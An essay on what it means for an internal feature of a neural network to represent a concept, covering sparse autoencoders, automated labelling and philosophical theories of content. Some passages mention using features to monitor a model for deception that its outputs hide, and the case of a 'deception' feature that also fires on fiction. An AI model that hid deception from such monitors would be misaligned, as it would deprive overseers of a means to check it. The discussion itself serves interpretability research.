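# What it is for an AI model's internal feature to represent a concept

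## Features, labels and the question of what a feature represents

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work involves picking out parts of a network's internal activity, called features, and giving each a short label such as "horse", "Golden Gate Bridge" or "positive sentiment". Researchers rely on these labels to explain why a model gave a certain answer, and some hope to use them to detect deception that a model's outputs do not reveal. But a label is a claim about the network and can be false. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over the closely related question of what makes a brain state about horses when nothing in the state itself looks like a horse.

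### Activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate results are called activations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that each layer of the network updates. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries. The activations change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training has set them.

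These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to decide which quantities to treat as single meaningful variables. The oldest choice is the neuron. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one unit in the middle layer of an MLP. In the simplest designs, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs a single number.

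A direction is a more general choice of feature than a single neuron. The researcher picks a vector d of the same length as the activation vector x, multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is large when x points the same way as d. A "horse direction" would give a large total when the input involves horses and a small one otherwise. A neuron is the special case in which d is zero for every unit except one.

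Many researchers moved away from neurons because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, a condition they call polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave the standard example: one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts to encode than neurons to encode them in spreads each concept over many neurons. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the mixture before they can name anything, and the usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. It consists of two equations:

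z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, written as a row of n numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and m columns, with m usually much larger than n, and b_enc is a list of m constants. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs it also sets all but the few largest values to zero. The result z is a list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero, and each position is one SAE unit. The decoder matrix W_dec has m rows and n columns, b_dec is a list of n constants, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

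Row i of W_dec is a direction in the original activation space. If only unit 77 and unit 4,012 are active on some token, with values 1.5 and 3, then x̂ is 1.5 times row 77 plus 3 times row 4,012 plus the constants b_dec. The SAE has in effect rewritten 768 opaque numbers as a short list of ingredients. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the training loss in its general form, which (leaving out an optional extra term) is

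‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. S(z) penalises using many units, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term involves a concept such as "horse". Training favours units that reconstruct the activations accurately while using few units at a time, and any names for the units come from a separate procedure.

### How researchers arrive at a label

*Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most automated labelling back to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Research groups vary the details but still follow the same basic procedure.

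The researcher first chooses a reference dataset of text or images, runs the model on it and records the feature's activity at every point. The evaluation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used articles totalling about 500,000 tokens for writing labels. Next the researcher collects the passages on which the feature was most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) took the 40 strongest examples for each feature, each with 32 tokens of surrounding text. It helps to mark where the activity occurred, and the pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts brackets around every token on which the feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum. A person or a language model then reads the passages and writes a label describing what they have in common, which that pipeline limits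 to twenty words. A second model usually scores the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

Language models now do most of the labeling because an SAE can have millions of units, too many for people to label. To handle that scale, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a widely used open-source pipeline, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Automated labeling is also cheap. In the language study above, writing labels for 540 features with this pipeline cost about $5, and scoring them cost another $45.

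Practitioners worry most about the choice of examples. A feature's strongest activations may all come from one narrow kind of passage, and a label written from them will then be too narrow. Several groups therefore add weaker examples. The recipe in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the feature's active range. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, go further and have an AI agent propose competing labels and write new prompts to test them against each other. But van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that a feature's score can shift a good deal depending on the reference dataset and which examples happen to be sampled.

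These refinements improve labels, but nearly all of them collect more of the same kind of evidence, namely what the input contains when the feature is active. A label may be a claim about something other than that evidence. For example, a doctor diagnoses measles from a rash, but the diagnosis is correct only if the patient is infected with the measles virus.

### Vehicle and content

It is hard to say what a feature represents, partly because researchers use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for things outside it. Williams (2024), a philosopher of cognitive science, shows in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* that even single well-known papers use the word both ways. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features to one another, which places features inside the network. The same paper mentions "dog related features,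 including heads", where the features are parts of a dog.

Philosophers usually distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as the activity of a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as dogs, curves or the Golden Gate Bridge. On a road map, the printed line is the vehicle and the road is the content. Using "feature" only for the vehicle is least confusing. If a researcher labels unit 4,012 of an SAE "horse", the unit is the feature, and the label is true if the unit represents horses.

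In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask interpretability researchers what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. There are three main candidate answers. On the correlational account, a feature represents what its activity reliably occurs with. On the causal-historical account, it represents what shaped it, usually whatever training selected it to track. On the use-based account, what a feature represents depends on what later parts of the network do with it.

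Some philosophers hold another view, that content rests on a match in structure between a whole system of internal states and some domain, as the layout of a map matches the layout of a town. But the three accounts above cover most of what a researcher could mean by attaching a short name to one unit. Williams and colleagues adopt a definition of representation that requires more than correlation. They reserve the word for internal components whose function is to carry information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A state that correlated with horses but that nothing in the network used would not qualify.

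### The horse and the cow at night

The accounts differ on a classic example from philosophy, usually credited to Jerry Fodor, which applies to neural networks with little change.

Suppose an image model contains a feature that is active on photographs of horses of every colour, from every angle, in fields and in stables, and inactive on photographs of dogs, cars and cows in daylight. A researcher follows the labelling routine and names it "horse". Later someone gives the model a photograph of a cow in a dark field, and the feature is strongly active.

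Suppose a feature labelled "horse" activates for a cow at night. One description is that the feature represents horses and this is a case of misrepresentation, meaning that the feature is active but what it represents is absent. Another is that the feature represents "horse or cow at night". On this reading the feature is accurate, and the researcher made the mistake by choosing too narrow a label.

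Both descriptions fit the activity record exactly, and both would fit a longer record with more night-time cows just as well. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out the second description the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the label. It is hard to avoid because any error a feature makes can be added to its label as one more thing the feature represents, and a feature whose label includes all its errors can never be wrong.

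A feature can misrepresent the picture without making the model's output wrong, since the model might still caption the picture "cow" if other features outweigh this one. The output may also be wrong only by a standard that people bring to it. A misprinted railway timetable, for example, is wrong because of what passengers use timetables for. The same applies when someone judges an image classifier by the captions they wanted from it. The harder question is whether facts about the system itself can make one of its states mistaken, whatever an onlooker wants from it. Philosophers have mostly asked this about brains.

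The answer matters for interpretability work. If the night cow is a case of misrepresentation, then an imperfect match between the feature's activity and horses does not count against the label "horse", and a researcher who demands a perfect match will reject a correct label or dismiss the feature as polysemantic. If it is not, the label is wrong. But a researcher who can call every mismatch a misrepresentation can defend any label against any evidence. The answer matters more when the label is "deception" and the feature is also active on a novelist's dialogue. Someone monitoring the model would need to know whether that activity is a false alarm from a deception detector or a correct signal from a detector of something broader, such as false statements of any kind.

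### The dispute over vehicles

Researchers do not agree on which internal states to label. There is now a good deal of evidence that SAEs do not recover the network's true units, which was supposed to settle the question. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, including a series on one layer of GPT-2 Small that ran from 768 to 98,304 units. When they inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. But the larger SAEs also contained units that look like compounds. When they trained a further SAE on the decoder directions of the first, it decomposed a unit for "Einstein" into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

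They explain the compounds with a toy network that encodes three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent these with six units, and a blue square then activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine units, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The training loss penalises active units, so it favours the nine. They advise choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

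The features an SAE learns depend on its random starting point and the amount of training data, as well as its size. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features, although other studies found that the spaces those features jointly span remain similar. The paper's own experiments varied the amount of training data. In one set of SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched those of a reference SAE (trained on 500 million tokens) after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference at these smaller budgets, so two SAEs can evidently produce similar reconstructions using different features.

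In 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE units do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the famous early examples of polysemanticity. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Many apparent mixtures of concepts turn out to have grown from a single theme. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,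 Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

Tigges and colleagues supported the case for neurons by showing that one model could do without the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested, with a 2.9% rise in its prediction loss. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. That makes a complete explanation of any one prediction very long, though it doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate. Hewitt (2026) criticized the case for directions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructing a single direction that steers a language model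 towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. If that is typical, a direction must be combined with a strength before it can count as the vehicle of a representation.

It seems clear that choosing the right vehicle does not also settle the right labels. The reasons for preferring one vehicle to another mostly concern accuracy, sparsity and reproducibility, and a unit can do well on all three while it remains unclear whether it represents only horses or both horses and cows at night. Finer units do not help much. A larger SAE might split the horse feature into one unit for horses in daylight and another for large dark shapes in fields. A cow at night would then activate the second unit, and someone would have to decide whether that unit means "large animal in the dark" or means "horse in the dark" and misrepresents the cow.

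To some extent, counting a neuron's jobs also depends on already having a view of what the neuron represents. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure changes with what one views as "one thing". A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines has one job or several, depending on what one takes it to represent.

Shone and Dunlap describe a single neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the vehicle in their case is not in dispute. The neuron pushes the model's output towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated label for the neuron, written in the usual way from the passages on which it is active, does not mention John.

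## The correlational account: a feature represents what it reliably occurs with

The labelling routine missed "John" because it used only the inputs on which the neuron was active. On the correlational account, those are the right inputs to examine, because a feature represents what its activity reliably occurs with, regardless of its effect on the output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, calls this the least restrictive concept of representation and finds it fairly common in machine learning. Philosophers developed the idea decades earlier, and their versions are much more careful than the one used in everyday machine learning work.

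### Dretske's definition of information

The classic version comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske wanted to explain how minds come to have contents, so he could not start from a notion of information that needs a mind to interpret it. A fingerprint carries information about who held the gun whether or not a detective ever looks at it. A summary that appeared two years later, Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition, which in symbols is:

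A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing at the source, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this previously uncertain fact certain.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then make F 91% likely and G 91% likely, and so carry both pieces of information, yet make the two together less than 90% likely and so fail to carry their combination. Information could also be lost in copying. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely, which is below the threshold even though each step met it. And with any threshold below 1, a signal could carry the information that something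 is true without enabling anyone to know it. Nobody knows that a ball is red merely because it came from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones.

The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be at the same temperature, because its reading would not have changed if the second room had been colder. Similarly, the match between a feature and a concept must hold across different collections of photographs, not just one. Researchers can check this more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can run the network on any image they like.

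The correlational account is attractive for labeling features because it requires only inputs and activations, so an outside auditor can apply it to a model whose developer discloses nothing about training. It also gives two networks with the same weights the same labels, given the same inputs, regardless of how they got those weights. A label also predicts when the feature will be active on new inputs, so people who disagree about the label can test it.

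The horse feature from the standard example shows where the strict definition fails. The numbers here are invented:

| Images | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1,000 | 950 |
| Cows at night | 20 | 15 |
| Everything else | 8,980 | 85 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,050 |

Given that the feature is active, the probability of a horse is 950/1,050, or about 0.905. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the feature carries no information that a horse is present. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes made this requirement his central objection. Dretske replied that some things count as fixed background, or "channel conditions". A voltmeter, for example, is informative even though its spring might one day turn to putty. But Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, answers that many sources of error are too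 ordinary to set aside, such as children who ring a doorbell and run away. The feature's hundred false alarms seem to be errors of this kind, since they occur on ordinary photographs.

A deeper difficulty for the correlational account is explaining error. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that a horse is present only if one is, so a signal cannot carry false information. Dretske explained error by adding that, through learning, a state acquires the function of carrying certain information but sometimes fails to carry it. With this addition, what a state represents depends on its history as well as its correlations.

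### Probabilistic versions

Later writers kept the statistics and dropped the certainty. For Scarantino, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to background data. The amount is

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

When the horse feature is active, the probability of a horse rises from 0.1 to 0.905, a change of 3.18 bits. The probability of a night cow rises from 0.002 to 0.014 (2.84 bits), and the probability of anything else falls (−3.47 bits). Averaging these changes over all combinations of signal and state gives mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), identified a signal's informational content with the whole list of changes in probability. The list is accurate, but it includes both horses and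 night cows, so a researcher who wants one short name for the feature still has to choose between them.

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, gives a rule for choosing. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state it as two inequalities. An internal state R represents S if:

1. P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other candidate S′, and
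2. P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other internal state R′.

The first condition compares things in the world, and the second compares internal states. The horse feature is active for 95% of horses and 75% of night cows, so it passes the first condition for "horse". If no other feature is a better sign of horses, it also passes the second, and its activity on a night cow is an error. Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, defends a similar view, that a neural response refers to whatever it has the highest statistical dependence with.

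So a purely statistical theory can allow for misrepresentation, even when it is common. Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 100 deceptive passages and on 500 of 10,000 passages of fictional dialogue. Most of its activity comes from fiction, but it is active on 90% of the deceptive passages and only 5% of the fictional ones, so the first condition still favours "deception".

Usher's rule gives the wrong answer when a look-alike triggers the state more reliably than the real thing. Artiga and Sebastián's example is the drone fly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it resembles a honeybee. As such mimics spread, bees may evolve to look less like typical bees. A drone fly could then be more likely than a bee to trigger a predator's "bee" state, and by Usher's rule the state would represent drone flies. That wouldn't explain why the predator avoids the insects, since drone flies are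 good to eat.

Usher's rule avoids the label "horse or cow at night" because the rate for a combined category is a weighted average of the rates for its parts (here 965/1,020, or 94.6%), and so can never exceed the highest of them. For the same reason, the rule favours labels that are too narrow. If the feature is active on all 400 of the horses that stand side-on in full sun, that description has a rate of 100% and replaces "horse" as the label. The philosopher Robert Rupert's version avoids this by considering only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. That may work for horses, but it helps little with features labelled "positive sentiment" or "do it yourself".

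### How label scoring applies the account

Automated scoring is a routine test based on the correlational account. It checks whether a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token of a new text. The score measures how well those predictions correlate with the actual activity. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses two tests that take less compute. In detection, the language model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model predicts whether they are the ones that activated the feature. None of these tests measures how the feature's activity affects the output of the model being studied.

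*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying idea explicit by defining a concept as a set of examples. The inputs that activate an SAE unit form one set, the inputs that people would call "horse" form another, and labelling the unit means matching the two. The paper measures the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of inputs activating the unit that the label covers) with recall (the share of inputs covered by the label that activate the unit).

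A label can have high precision but low recall, and the usual routine, which starts from activating examples, does not directly check for this. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often features fail to activate on text similar to their activating examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without any label, had it write ten more of the same sort, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They sampled 10,000 features from a million-unit SAE for Gemma 2 2B and kept the 2,061 that were common and stable enough to test. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

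The features' failure to activate was not due to flaws in the generated texts. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Only about 6% of the well-scored features failed this badly, so the result does little to discredit automated labels in general, though the filtering may have favoured simpler features. The failures still matter for monitoring, because a feature labelled "harmful requests" that misses half of them is unreliable for detecting such requests, even if the label fits the passages where the feature is active.

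### The disjunction problem in numbers

F1 has a convenient form. Let A be the number of inputs on which the feature is active, C the number that the label covers, and T the number in both groups. Then F1 = 2T/(A + C). For the two candidate labels:

- "horse": 2 × 950 / (1,050 + 1,000) = 0.927
- "horse or cow at night": 2 × 965 / (1,050 + 1,020) = 0.932

The feature makes 150 errors if it means "horse" (100 false alarms and 50 misses) and 140 if it means "horse or cow at night", so the second label fits better. Mutual information gives the same ranking, with 0.377 bits for the first label and 0.384 for the second. Choosing a label by fit favours the one on which the feature makes fewer errors, so this method cannot identify a case in which the label is right and the feature is wrong.

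The result does not depend on these particular numbers, because adding a group of inputs to a label raises its F1 whenever the feature is active on a share of the group greater than half the label's current F1. For "horse" the threshold is about 46%, and the feature is active on 75% of night cows. Adding the other 85 activating images to the second label, one by one, brings F1 to 0.974. Removing the 50 horses and 5 night cows on which the feature was inactive brings it to 1, but the label is then just a list of the images on which the feature was active.

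One response is to accept labels of this kind. Zhang and colleagues treat whatever set of inputs activates a unit as a concept, so that a unit counts as polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict activity, and the label "horse or cow at night" does help a user predict when the feature will be active. But the feature can then never be mistaken. Baker and colleagues illustrate this problem with a person whose glasses flip the image that reaches the eyes. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet the wearer reaches left for things on the right. Information alone gives no reason to call this misrepresentation.

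A list of images also gives no prediction about the next image, so it makes sense to penalise complicated labels. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche, 2018) proposes treating hypotheses about meaning as statistical models and comparing them with the Akaike information criterion. In effect, this criterion takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. It would rule out the list, but it does not favour "horse" over the disjunctive label here. Each of these two labels needs two parameters, one rate of activity for images that it covers and one for the rest, so the penalty is the same. The disjunctive label fits better by about 53 units, and counting a third parameter against it would reduce that difference by only one.

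### Ideal conditions and asymmetric dependence

An older reply, of a kind Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977, is that only causes at work under good conditions fix what a state represents. Cows activate the feature only in the dark, a poor condition for seeing animals, so they don't help fix what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Fodor's objections. One is that the state might mean "horse in good light" rather than "horse". Another is that, even if it does mean "horse" in good light, we still need to explain why it keeps that meaning in the dark, where it might instead mean "horse or cow".

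Even if we remove the 20 night cows from the dataset, "horse" only ties with the other label, because the two then cover exactly the same images and both score 0.934. A researcher would choose "horse" because it is shorter, or because people already have the word, but neither reason is a fact about the network.

Fodor's own solution relies on which connections depend on which. A night cow can activate the feature only because horses can, Fodor would say, whereas horses would activate it even if night cows did not. The theory has three conditions. A state X means "horse" if:

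1. it is a law that horses cause X;
2. for anything else that causes X, its power to do so depends on the horse law, while the horse law does not depend on it;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean "food".

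In a trained network, researchers could try to test the second condition by editing the weights. If the network learned to notice horns, night cows would stop activating the feature but horses would still activate it, as Fodor requires. Researchers would also have to break the connection with horses and see whether night cows stopped activating the feature too, but the result depends on how they break it. An edit that makes the feature ignore animal outlines removes both connections. An edit that stops the feature from activating in bright scenes prevents most horses from activating it but still lets night cows do so. To get the right answer, researchers have to decide which edits count, and the theory gives no obvious way to do that without already knowing what the feature means.

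Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not horses can trigger it, which violates the second condition. Interpretability researchers routinely do the equivalent when they set a feature's value by hand. Critics have also asked why such dependencies should exist at all. Explaining them by saying that the system mistakes the cow for a horse assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

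### Errors that the system could detect

On another proposal, a feature's activity is an error when it leads the system to make wrong predictions. Suppose an image model fills in missing parts of pictures, and someone covers the head of the cow in the dark field. The horse feature becomes active, and the model paints a horse's head. The full photograph shows that this was wrong. If the model had painted something halfway between the two animals, "horse or cow at night" would be a more plausible label.

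Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, develops the idea into a theory on which a representation's content is whatever it tends to carry better information about as the system learns from its prediction errors. If further learning would stop the feature from responding to cows at night, the feature was already about horses. Otherwise, the disjunctive label "horse or cow at night" is right.

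This seems the most promising of the replies, because the standard of correctness no longer comes from a human onlooker. But it goes well beyond correlation, since it appeals to how the system uses the feature and to how it would change. Buckner also designed it for whole animals that keep learning, whereas a deployed language model usually has fixed weights. Applying the reply to such a model means asking what further training would do, and the answer may vary with the data and the objective. The errors it identifies are also errors at the model's own task, which is predicting text. If the narrator of a story mistakes a cow for a horse, a language model that predicts the word "horse" next is correct.

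### Token, text or thing in the world

Even a perfect correlation leaves open how far out into the world a label should reach. Philosophers call this the distality problem. A dog causes a pattern of light, which causes activity in the retina, which causes activity in the brain, and the last of these correlates with every earlier stage. In a language model, the chain behind a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" runs roughly like this:

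bridge → what people write about it → tokens → feature

If each stage in such a chain affects later stages only through the ones between them, the feature cannot share more information with the bridge than with the text, or more with the text than with the tokens. This follows from a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. The tokens completely determine the feature's value, since the network computes it from them. A rule that selects whatever the feature depends on most strongly can therefore never rank the bridge above the text or the tokens. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity should correlate even better with earlier stages of visual processing than with faces, but nobody thinks that it represents those stages.

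Eliasmith answers by excluding anything that falls under the system's own computational description. That removes the tokens and the earlier layers, but Artiga and Sebastián object that some states do represent other states of the same system. A language model feature that is active only on a particular token is a simple example, since "this token" is surely a good label for it. Artiga and Sebastián add that the exclusion leaves in candidates outside the system, such as things that merely look like faces.

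Asymmetric dependence has the same problem. If horses came to look different, they would stop activating the feature, but the old horse-like appearance would still activate it. The feature's connection with horses depends on its connection with the appearance, not the other way round, so by this account the feature means "horse-like appearance".

Experiments can rule out some labels. If a feature is also active on translations and paraphrases that share no words with the original passages, a label naming one word is wrong. But experiments cannot single out one label, because the disjunctive label "any of the token sequences that activate it" still fits at least as well as "the bridge". Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, examined 8 purely probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle disjunction and some distality, but none could handle both.

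Some theorists would accept the nearer content for models of text. Isaac (2018) argues that words carry natural meaning about other words, roughly as smoke means fire, and that this partly explains how words behave in language. On such a view, a feature in a language model might represent patterns of words without representing a bridge.

### Dependence on the reference dataset

How well a feature correlates with a concept can depend heavily on the set of inputs used to measure it. Suppose we add another 980 images of cows at night to the set used for the horse feature, and the feature is active on 75% of them, as before. The F1 of "horse" falls from 0.927 to 0.682, while that of "horse or cow at night" falls only to 0.898. The two descriptions scored almost the same on the original images, but the second now scores much higher, even though the network has not changed.

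Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration on a real model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied a language model widely used at the time. They found that the sentences that most activated a neuron could suggest a single simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any ordinary collection of text covers. BERT is now obsolete, but the problem persists, as van der Ben and colleagues' 2026 finding about unstable scores shows.

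Usher's rule does somewhat better than F1 here because the feature's rates, 95% for horses and 75% for night cows, stay the same however many of each the dataset contains. But this helps only when the proportions of known categories change. If the dataset has no night cows, their rate can't be measured, and if all its horses stand in fields, "horse" and "animal in a field" may be hard to tell apart.

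The sensible remedy is to test on inputs that break up such combinations, as Dretske's demand for a lawful connection suggests, and to say which inputs a label is based on. An auditor might reasonably choose the inputs a model will receive in use, while a researcher might choose its training inputs. The two choices could give different labels for the same feature, and the correlational account does not seem to offer a principled way to choose between them.

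### Chance matches

Large networks also make it easy to find correlations that mean nothing. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large models converge on similar internal representations because they all approximate the same reality. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the opportunities for accidental matches grow as models get larger. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared and more modest, local ones remained.

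That dispute concerns similarity between whole models, but the same arithmetic applies to individual features. Suppose a researcher has 100 sentences labelled for sentiment and looks for the unit that correlates best with the labels. If the units are independent of one another and of sentiment, and their values follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will typically show a correlation of about 0.3. The best of 32,768 will show about 0.4, so adding units strengthens chance matches only slowly. With 10,000 sentences instead of 100, that 0.4 falls to about 0.04.

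Statisticians have methods for deciding how many such finds to believe. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one to an SAE with 32,768 units on the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that imitates its correlations with the other features but has no link of its own to sentiment. A classifier then receives both, and a feature passes if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. The number of copies that outweigh their originals is used to estimate how many features passed by chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries on average, and 129 passed.

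Enkhbayar concludes that about three quarters of the tested features carry no signal relevant to the task, which is more than the method can show. The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so the list of 129 selected features is better supported than the dismissal of the other 383. A feature that largely duplicates another may be missed because the classifier needs only one of the two. The limit on false discoveries depends on how well a bell curve approximates the features' activity, and a bell curve is a poor fit for SAE features, which are zero most of the time.

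Methods like this can show that a correlation is real, but they do not solve the problem of the cow at night. The feature responds to cows at night as regularly as it responds to many horses, and it would do so again in any new sample that included such cows.

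## The causal-historical account: a feature represents what shaped it

On the causal-historical account, what a feature represents depends on how it came to be in the network, a fact that no sample of images contains. Two features could have identical activity records and still represent different things if training produced them for different reasons.

Philosophers have defended three different views of this kind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that a word refers to whatever lies at the start of the causal chain behind its present use. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Karen Neander and, in later work, Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that selection gave it this function. Nicholas Shea keeps the idea of function but argues that feedback within a single system's lifetime can also create functions, without evolution.

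### Reference through a causal chain

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke points out that many people who use the name "Feynman" know only that he was a famous physicist, which is true of many other people, yet they still refer to Feynman. His explanation is that someone gave a baby that name, other people picked it up, and each meant to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Putnam held a similar view of words like "water", which referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. If they are right, nobody could find out what a name refers to by looking inside a speaker's head, and speakers can refer to something even if most of their beliefs about it are false.

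Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this idea to an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which its developers train on millions of old loan cases already scored by human assessors. SmartCredit's history includes nothing like a christening, and the network has no intentions about how to use a word. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training fixes what its output refers to in a more abstract way. On their account, the output is about high risk because the scoring function rewarded the network for matching cases that people had coded as high risk, so SmartCredit is wrong if it later gives that output for a safe applicant.

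Suppose the programmer who prepared the data mistakenly marked three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The causal account is then compatible with two interpretations of the feature. It could represent "high risk", which the programmer meant to mark, or "high risk, or one of A, B and C", which is what the marked cases actually have in common. The scoring function also matters. If the network lowers its estimate for a truly risky applicant from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty rises by less than 2% under a squared-error score (the Brier score) and by 50% under a logarithmic score. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. The simplest property that fits its outputs well might be "high risk" on one score and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk" on the other. They would settle such questions by choosing the interpretation that gives the network's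 users the most knowledge. That policy is sensible for a bank, but it makes the feature's content depend partly on what onlookers want.

A bigger limitation for labelling features is that this view needs someone to do the original naming. During training, nobody specifies what a network's intermediate units stand for, and language models learn mostly from text that nobody has sorted into categories. Cappelen and Dever apply the view to outputs and set internal states aside as a harder problem.

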